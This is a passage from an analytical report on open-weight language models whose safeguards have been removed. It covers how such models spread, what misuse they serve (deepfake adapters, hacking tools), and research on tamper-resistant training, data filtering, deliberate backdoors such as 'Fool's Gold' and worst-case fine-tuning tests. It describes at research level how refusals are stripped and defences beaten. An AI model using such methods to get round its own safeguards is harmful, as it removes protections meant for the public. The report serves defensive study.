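10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub applications using safety-removed models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated program appeared. It coincided with the growth of a separate registry, from which a user can download and start a compressed model with one command. About 43% of the applications mention that registry in their instructions, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of safety-removed models, which the registry offers by default, is used in 30%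 of the applications. Developers apparently care more about how easily they can run a model than about how many models they can choose from.

### Why deleting a model seldom gets rid of it

Suppose that a hub decides to remove a safety-removed model, and that each copy of it, including the original, has a 90% chance of being found and deleted. If the copies' fates are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them disappear is

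0.9ⁿ

There are 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 originals, so the average model exists in about 3.4 versions, counting the original. All of a model's versions disappear about 70% of the time. One prolific maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, or an average of 10.4 versions per model. With that many versions, all of them disappear only about a third of the time. Otherwise, at least one survives, and anyone can copy it again.

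To have a 90% chance of eliminating a model with 10.4 versions, the hub would need a 99% chance of finding and deleting each version. For an average model, it would need a 97% chance.

The number of copies varies widely from one original to another. Excluding that one maker's models, originals have about 1.9 copies each on average, and many probably have none. A model that nobody has copied disappears 90% of the time, so deletion works better on obscure models than on popular ones.

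This assumes that removals are independent. If they aren't, complete removal could be more or less likely. Many derivatives name their parent, so a hub that finds one version can often find the rest and delete them together. If the hub always deleted all or none of them, it would succeed 90% of the time however many there were. But it can't delete copies held elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified had spread to other platforms. If one of those platforms never deletes anything, the chance of complete removal is zero. Privately held files have the same effect, as Microsoft found when people re-uploaded WizardLM 2.

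After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed models it had published. 10a Labs says copies of these models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. In most cases the originals probably remained too, since the account had only repackaged other people's work.

10a Labs argues that the supply is most concentrated among the copiers, so acting against a few of them would affect more of it than acting against makers. That is true, but the gain is smaller than one might expect from the 52% figure. If everything from the top three copiers vanished, an average model would still have about 2.1 versions. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of deleting all of them would rise from 70% to 80%.

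Other people could also take over the work. Compression is easy, and the top three have a large share because of convenience rather than special ability. A new service might take a while to attract users, and having fewer people with easy access during that time may be useful, but it would not remove the models.

### What people build with them

Most use of these versions happens on private computers and is hard to track, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out. Researchers have to rely on what people publish, such as software, websites and forum posts.

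10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use a model with its safeguards removed, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots make up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. The company classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

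None of the applications is classed as harmless. A program that summarises files on its owner's laptop would count as ambiguous if it used a model with its safeguards removed, because it could be misused like almost any other software. The 75% classed as ambiguous is therefore not evidence of widespread, partly hidden misuse. The 25% comes from machine classification that nobody checked by hand.

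In a smaller search, Lin and colleagues got a very different result. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 repositories and agreed on 229 that used such models. They judged most of these benign and only 14 (6%) malicious. None of the 14 was a hacking tool; 11 offered sexual role-play and three offered sexual stories.

The two studies covered different periods, used different search terms and defined "malicious" differently, so it's hard to say which share is closer to the truth. Having two people read each application is more trustworthy than one pass by a language model, but 10a Labs found seven times as many applications and included those from the second half of 2025, when the number was growing fastest. Its list contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs dedicated to generating malware. The applications average about seven stars (a star is GitHub's version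 of a like), so many may have hardly any users.

Sex is a much more common theme than crime. Lin and colleagues checked the tags and descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied and found 3,446 for sexual role-play, 2,369 for sexual stories and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, with some models in more than one group. They count all of these functions as malicious. That label is too broad for erotic fiction about adults, which is legal in many countries, though some of the role-play involved children.

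They also found 52 websites that run on these models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers searched for services that advertise a lack of restrictions, so these proportions don't describe AI websites in general. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and its paid memberships started at $19.99 a month. According to earlier reports, it offered role-play prompts involving the sexual abuse of children. The service banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones to get around the ban.

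Businesses and hobbyists use the same models with safeguards removed. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that paid the creator of a well-known family of such models to make another. Hobbyists then published 73 copies of the new model on Hugging Face, and the service sells access to it alongside mainstream closed models.

Criminals discuss these models too, but the evidence from forums is limited. Of 16,106 listings that Lin and colleagues collected from three underground forums, 32 concerned models without safeguards. About 20 of those promoted applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a cheap substitute for the malicious chatbots that other criminals sell. Criminals can download a model without posting about it, so the number of users could be much higher.

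### Legitimate reasons to want one

Security testing is perhaps the clearest legitimate use. A company may hire testers to attack its systems and report weaknesses. The testers need working attack code, so a model that refuses to write it is of little use to them. Criminals need the same code, so readers can seldom tell from a description of a cybersecurity tool who will use it.

Researchers who study harmful text and people who build filters for abusive messages also need examples of such text, which a model that refuses to write it can't supply. Lin and colleagues compiled the answers from their tests into a collection that other researchers can use.

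Other users want fewer unnecessary refusals. Lin and colleagues found 390 models for medical advice and anatomy, subjects on which a cautious model may refuse an ordinary question. It may also refuse novelists writing about murder or historians writing about atrocities. Some refusals reflect the laws of the developer's country, and a person in Taiwan who wants that poem about sovereignty has a good reason to prefer a model that will write it.

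These users may not need every safeguard removed. Sokhansanj suggests that models people could adjust to their own values might reduce demand for versions with no safeguards. That seems plausible for the novelist and the historian, but less so for the security tester, who needs the output that a developer would most want to block. None of the three surveys measured how many users fall into each group.

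### Deepfake derivatives of image models

The number of safety-removed versions on a hub measures their availability, and the number of applications roughly measures their use. Neither measures added harm, which is the harm people do with these models minus the harm the same people would have done with other tools. To estimate that, an investigator needs to know which other tools those people had, such as a search engine, photo-editing software or a closed model.

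Image models provide the strongest evidence of added harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines derivatives that produce realistic pictures of particular people. Most are adapters, which add a person's likeness to a general image model, so making one does not usually involve removing a safeguard. Closed image services can filter out requests for such pictures, but filters do little when people run an open model on their own computers.

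The researchers found that by the end of 2024, Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models, had 34,439 derivatives tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Uploads increased sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, the family of image models that includes FLUX.1-dev. By December, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 of these derivatives a month, and 44% of new Flux adapters on the site depicted a real person.

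The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of Flux and an older model, Stable Diffusion. About 2,000 were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. Nearly all the deepfake models were on Civitai, with just under 200 on Hugging Face. Some of the subjects were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models tagged "celebrity" were also tagged "Instagram", and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

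As with safety-removed language models, a few accounts were very active. One account had uploaded 975 of the 34,439 derivatives, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. Money does not seem to be the main motive, since tips from other users totaled only about $1,500 across all the models.

The evidence that people want these models for sexual images is strong but indirect. Only 77 of the models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work), although 4,998 were tagged "sexy". Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. Some descriptions mention training on sexual images, and 14 of the 100 most downloaded models depict performers in adult films. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count the images people make at home.

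Photo-editing software could already produce fake nude pictures, as the researchers acknowledge, but each one took time and skill. With a deepfake derivative, someone without the time or skill can make as many as they like. The people depicted have not consented, and no legitimate purpose comparable to security testing would explain thousands of sexualised models of real women. These derivatives therefore probably add a lot of harm, though its size is unknown. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload far worse models, meant for making images of child sexual abuse.

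### Cyberattacks and weapons

The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The hacking software began as a tool for legitimate security testing, and the resellers sell unauthorised access to models over the internet.

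The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The added harm could still be large, because AI also made the attacks faster and cheaper. For example, a criminal who can afford 100 attempts a month and succeeds in 1% of them has one victim a month. With no improvement in technique, a 90% fall in the cost per attempt would let the same budget pay for 1,000 attempts and produce ten victims.

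It is unclear how much of this comes from versions with safeguards removed. The agency's statement concerns open models in general, and an attacker may be able to use an unmodified one by describing the job as a security test. The statement also mentions illegal resellers, so attackers who lost access to open models could turn to them instead, probably at a higher price. The report is good evidence that open models help attackers, but much weaker evidence that this help depends on removing refusals.

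The most serious worry is that these models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and it is also the one with the least public evidence. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, demonstrate models with their safeguards removed. According to WNYC, one of the members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that people could use such software to build these weapons, and that it was available on "kind of the black market". The models are available on ordinary public websites.

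A demonstration of this kind shows that a model will answer, but not whether the answer would help. Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, so a safety-removed version can offer at most what its base model had already learned. To estimate the added harm, researchers would have to compare people who have such a model with similar people who have only a search engine and a library. They could infer little about a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the result for one with 8 billion, and they would need to repeat the comparison whenever a developer released a more capable base model.

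## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

A developer has two main ways to try to limit harm from a model's descendants before releasing it. One is tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make the released weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In the germline comparison, this is an attempt to block certain mutations. The other is data filtering, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of the base model so that no descendant inherits it.

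An open model's safeguards have to be in the weights. Companies with closed models also use separate programs to screen requests and answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running an open model can switch these programs off.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known method of tamper-resistant training is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and runs two nested loops. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would to restore a dangerous ability. The outer loop measures how dangerous the copy has become, discards it, and adjusts the original weights so that the same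 attack would achieve less next time. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran the outer loop 750 times.

The training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of D(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × R(θ)

The loss D is low when the attacked copy is still safe. R is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as it did before. The two λs set how much each goal counts. Ordinary safety training measures danger only at θ, the weights the developer releases, so it does not favor weights that stay safe after someone changes them. TAR instead measures danger at attack(θ), the attacked copy's weights. Tracing how each original weight affects the result of a whole attack may be impractical, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original weights.

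A toy example shows why this is difficult. Let x be the distance between the released weights and the best weights for the harmful task, and let the attacker's loss be x²/2. The gradient is x, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each step leaves 90% of the distance. After 64 steps, only about 0.1% remains. If the defender makes the starting distance ten times larger, the attacker needs only 22 more steps to get equally close. Distance alone is therefore a poor defence, and the defender has to find weights from which the attacker's steps don't improve the model at the harmful task. Moving to such weights can damage everything else the model does, which is why the formula includes R.

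The choice of D also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for giving the attacker a high loss, the model learned to make the loss jump in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker then recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next token eventually worked at all 64 steps.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%. The paper then reports up to 26 attacks on each model, which run for 500 steps by default.

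| Subject | WMDP score, undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

After the same attacks, models with four other defences scored between 61% and 66% on biosecurity, so TAR looked like a big advance. However, it also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, harmful test requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

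### What independent tests found

The results did not hold up well. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original attacks on a TAR model five times each, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score. The scores Tamirisa and colleagues reported were within the range of the five runs, so their measurements were correct but too few. RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise, failed in much the same way. Small changes to the training software or settings made both defences fail more consistently.

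Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on text that contained none of the restricted knowledge it was meant to forget, and its biosecurity score largely recovered. Training can't teach a model facts that aren't in the data, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and "unlearning" is a misleading name for what these methods do. There was simpler evidence from an earlier TAR model, which scored at chance in the standard test format but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in a chat format and let it answer freely.

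Averaging was another problem. Tamirisa and colleagues reported a mean over 28 attacks in an earlier version of their work, and 20 of those attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. A mean is useful for tracking progress, but a real attacker can use whichever attack works best.

A broader test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. It tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully and convincingly harmful). A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Tampering pushed every model's harm score above 0.74, including those of five models with published defences. The TAR model's highest harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended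 model's, but it scored only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some of the defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. A tuned version of one defence, Booster, reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences may help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing a few harmful examples among them, but they won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

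Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but that in tests by other people the best methods last several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that figure. Part of the gap comes from stopping the tests too soon. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences, varying only the length of training while keeping the data and the attacker's objective fixed. Protection eroded as training continued, which matters because the attacker chooses how long to train.

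### What a claim of durability has to specify

Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from the way safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would state how much computing power and data the attacker had, which methods they could use, and how useful the model had to remain afterwards.

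To check whether a test gives the attacker enough computing power, *A Few Steps Further* recommends doubling the attacker's effort and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often, a method from earlier research on attacks against AI systems. If success increases, the first test was too weak. Most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

The range of methods is harder to cover. Tse and colleagues say a worst-case analysis should include pruning, quantization, distillation and merging as well as fine-tuning, and they report that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these methods. A developer therefore has to assess a distribution of possible descendants. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is still incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with fewer resources and without changing the weights.

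Attackers and defenders both need the model to stay useful. Hossain and colleagues found that when they maximised Qwen3-8B's harm score without this constraint, its general score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that complies with every request but knows very little poses little threat. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a defender could make a model extremely tamper-resistant by overwriting all its weights with noise, but the model would then be useless.

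Even a well-specified claim about a single attacker can mislead, because an open model faces all of them. If n people try independently to break a safeguard and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had made models with their safeguards removed. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a new defence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%. Keeping that chance under 10% would require a defence that each account had only about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of breaking. These figures assume independent attempts, but people share methods, and most makers of these models probably have no interest in weapons. Still, anyone who succeeds can upload the result for everyone else to download. Some may keep it private, which limits its spread but not what they can do with it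 themselves.

Raising the cost of an attack helps less than it seems to, because one attacker can share the altered model with many people. If breaking a safeguard costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use the resulting model, the cost is $10 each. A forum post titled *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that AI models can increasingly do the engineering work for an attacker, so the first successful attack should also become cheaper. That seems right, though cheaper engineering may matter less if the main obstacle is obtaining good data.

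A defence's average success rate is a reasonable measure of how well it protects against accidents. If it prevents 80% of accidental losses of refusals, 80% fewer makers of derivatives have that problem, and one person's accident doesn't undo anyone else's protection.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

The most promising result so far comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a dataset, then trained language models from scratch on what remained. The team came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

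Their filter had two stages. They first used a Llama model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the topics they wanted to exclude. A simple search then checked every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 91% of the documents passed this stage, which took very little computation. In the second stage, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents read the rest and decided which to exclude. Its purpose was to keep harmless biology documents that used the same terms. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

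The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, 8.42% of those in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models and an unfiltered comparison model each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

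It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

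The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. They trained for about 10,000 steps, both with adapters and by changing all the weights. The filtered models resisted throughout, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It did better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions before any tampering, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. The same articles did not weaken the filtered models' resistance, because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

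The 10,000-step figure deserves some caution because it comes from the people who built the defence, and TAR also looked strong when its developers tested it. Hossain and colleagues did not test models of this kind. However, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models harder than any of the earlier studies they compared, and they published the models so that others could try. They also acknowledge that tests like theirs can only show the minimum an attacker could achieve.

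An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 cards, which comes to about $95 at the March 2026 price of the slightly older H100. The researchers think good data would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody knows how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. Anyone who assembled the data could also retrain the model and share the result.

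The experiment has other limits. The models handled only text, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than popular models of the same size. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. A filter that catches 99% of 50,000 dangerous documents still leaves 500. Casper and colleagues list whether bigger models need stricter filtering as an open question.

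O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information, not just leaving them ignorant. They had another model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and mixed these into the training data. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit quirks in the test.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

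A model that never learned some information in training can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the summary, so the two defences complemented each other. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

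How serious this is depends on how much the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it adds little, because a person could also find any information that a search tool can. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a long task that requires knowing what to look for and how the pieces fit together. Experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suggest the same could be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would still be less helpful, even with a search tool, than one that has it, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

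The same property can be useful for a closed model. The company could train the model without information on dangerous biology, then connect it to a database of that information only for trusted users. An open model's developer can't control who gives the model the missing information.

### Which harms filtering can address

Researchers had mixed results when they tried to build in other safeguards from the start. Safety pretraining filters out unsafe text, rewrites some of it as educational or cautionary material, tags harmful passages and adds examples of refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) took 1.7-billion-weight models trained with different combinations of these steps and applied a simple edit that suppresses refusals while a model runs. They tested the models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.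 Models trained with only some of the steps often lost their refusals, while the one trained with all of them still refused most harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. Both results can be true, because spreading safety training over many features probably makes it harder to remove with a single edit, but retraining can change all of those features at once. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that their edit removed none of Qwen3's refusals. Hossain and colleagues used other methods to produce high harm scores in several Qwen3 models, so surviving this one edit is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are durable.

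O'Brien and colleagues offer a good explanation for why filtering works on biology but not on refusals. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. Without those documents, it can't reconstruct the facts. Abusiveness and willingness to help with a crime are tendencies that require no special knowledge. A model trained on ordinary text already has what it needs to write an insult, and a little fine-tuning is enough to make it do so. Some researchers even suspect that a model must be exposed to bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

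Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction and add some others. Casper and O'Brien led both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation. The last row of this table follows from how people make deepfake adapters.

| Kind of harm | Does filtering help? | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge of a whole dangerous field | Yes, on the evidence so far | The facts are precise and come from few documents |
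| A narrow topic within a science the model otherwise knows | Apparently not much | The model may fill the gap from related text |
| Hacking | Unclear | Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge |
| Abusive text or willingness to help with crimes | Little | It takes no special knowledge |
| Tasks for which the user can supply the information | No | The information arrives after training |
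| Fake pictures of a particular person | Little | The adapter's maker supplies the photographs |

Filtering therefore mainly addresses fears about weapons of mass destruction and does very little about the sexual role-play and deepfakes that make up much of the observed misuse.

### Making tampered models unreliable

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, instead assumes that somebody will succeed in removing the refusals and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. Like TAR, the method simulates an attack during training, but it trains the attacked copy to answer dangerous chemical and biological questions fluently but with a critical error. Separate terms in the loss preserve the released model's refusals and ordinary answers.

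To check that a model can learn a behavior that appears only after an attack, Russinovich trained one to produce a harmless marker phrase. When the training included the simulated attack, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78% of answers before the attack and 0.14% afterwards.

Russinovich then applied the full method to eight models, and seven met the targets set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw, according to an AI judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. Nothing in an answer marks it as wrong, so an attacker would have to check every important detail, which is slow and costly in these fields.

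Repeated sampling can partly get around this defence. With 64 answers to each question, an attacker with no outside knowledge could assemble a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of test prompts on one model, and for considerably more on some others. If the attacker could also verify details, the figure for the first model rose to about 42%. The defence also fails if a clean version of the same model is public, so it can't protect models that have already been released. False answers about dangerous chemistry may also create different dangers, and Russinovich regards making them safe as an unsolved problem.

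The method amounts to a backdoor that the developer deliberately plants, and removing the model's refusals triggers it. Copying could for once help the defender, because compressed copies of a safety-removed version would presumably inherit its errors, and the people who made or downloaded them might not notice. But knowing that the developer trained a model to give false answers doesn't make its answers easier to trust. A legitimate researcher who needs a model without refusals would find it as hard as a criminal would to tell which answers are right.

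### Open technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, ten of which concern training data, tamper-resistant training or testing. On training data, they ask about the differences between harms and the effect of model size. They also ask whether filters can work across many languages and in images, and whether a model can work out dangerous facts from documents that each look harmless. If it can, a filter that checks one document at a time will miss those facts.

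Some researchers suggest running tamper-resistant training for much longer or during the original training, and using a wider variety of simulated attacks. They also propose studying models that are truly ignorant of a subject, such as those from *Deep Ignorance*, to learn what a method of removing knowledge should aim for. They accept that there may be a fundamental limit to what anyone can remove after training. No one has found a tamper-resistant way to stop a model from using harmful information in its prompt.

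Researchers have studied fine-tuning more than any other form of tampering, and have yet to test tamper-resistant methods properly against merging, quantization or distillation. Nobody knows which small set of attacks would adequately represent the rest, and trying every combination of settings is too expensive for one model, let alone for thousands of derivatives. It is also unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to make tampering meaningfully harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the real-world effectiveness of these methods as a key gap in the evidence.

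Developers have published little about safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they reported. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported the results of deliberately fine-tuning its own model to be harmful. It found that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

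## Limits on release, hosting and use

A developer whose safeguards can't survive tampering can still decide whether to publish the weights. After publication, decisions about limits pass to the hubs that host copies, the businesses that run them, and the governments with authority over either. Each can restrict only some of the model's users.

### Withholding a model or releasing it in stages

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Each stage gave the company time to look for misuse before the next. A developer today can do something similar by selling online access for some months before it publishes the weights. It can see what people attempt and block abusive customers, but it learns little about what they could do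 after fine-tuning the model.

Withholding a model doesn't stop other developers from releasing theirs. In CFG's example from 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially able to help people make weapons of mass destruction. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous.

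The benefit of withholding a model lasts until someone else publishes a comparable one. For hacking, that may not be long. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose a tiered system. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release, and developers might give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. Restricting access this way is vulnerable to leaks because every verified user would hold a complete copy. The first LLaMA leaked even though Meta vetted applicants.

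### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers have usually tested an open model's safety by checking how often it refuses harmful requests. But people can remove the refusals, and this test measures little of what they could then do with the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers instead tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning.

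OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while answering specialist questions. The training data included laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

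OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the results with those of DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model, which are open models that an attacker could already download.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge that is rarely written down, and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search. It also beat the human experts on a test about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero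 on that test because it refused to answer, so testing only the released version would not have shown a developer what the model knew.

Training did little to improve the model's hacking. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would probably alert the owner of a live system.

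According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also found that some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests, and it released the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training. The comparison with the High threshold could understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

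Filtering had little visible effect in this case. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. A model can still learn most of what is in a set of documents on a topic from half of them, which fits with the better results in *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers tried to remove the whole subject.

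Petropoulos and colleagues object that comparing a release with existing models sets a standard that shifts as new models are released. If developers publish only models that score no more than 3 points above the best open model on some dangerous ability, ten successive releases could each pass and together raise the best open model's score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

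Petropoulos and colleagues also complain that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. SecureBio gave OpenAI some outside evidence, but nobody outside the company had the authority to stop the release. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

### Gated downloads and licences

Developers can set conditions for downloading a model. On Hugging Face, users who want a gated model must share contact details and accept the developer's terms, and some developers approve each request by hand. Gating gives the developer a list of names and may deter casual users. But it applies only to the developer's own page, and a user who gets access can upload an ungated copy or derivative.

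A licence sets conditions on what people do with a model after downloading it. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes Meta's terms for Llama 3.2. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission, and the licence lists forbidden uses. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma think BadLlama, a version of an earlier Llama with its safeguards removed, plausibly broke Meta's terms.

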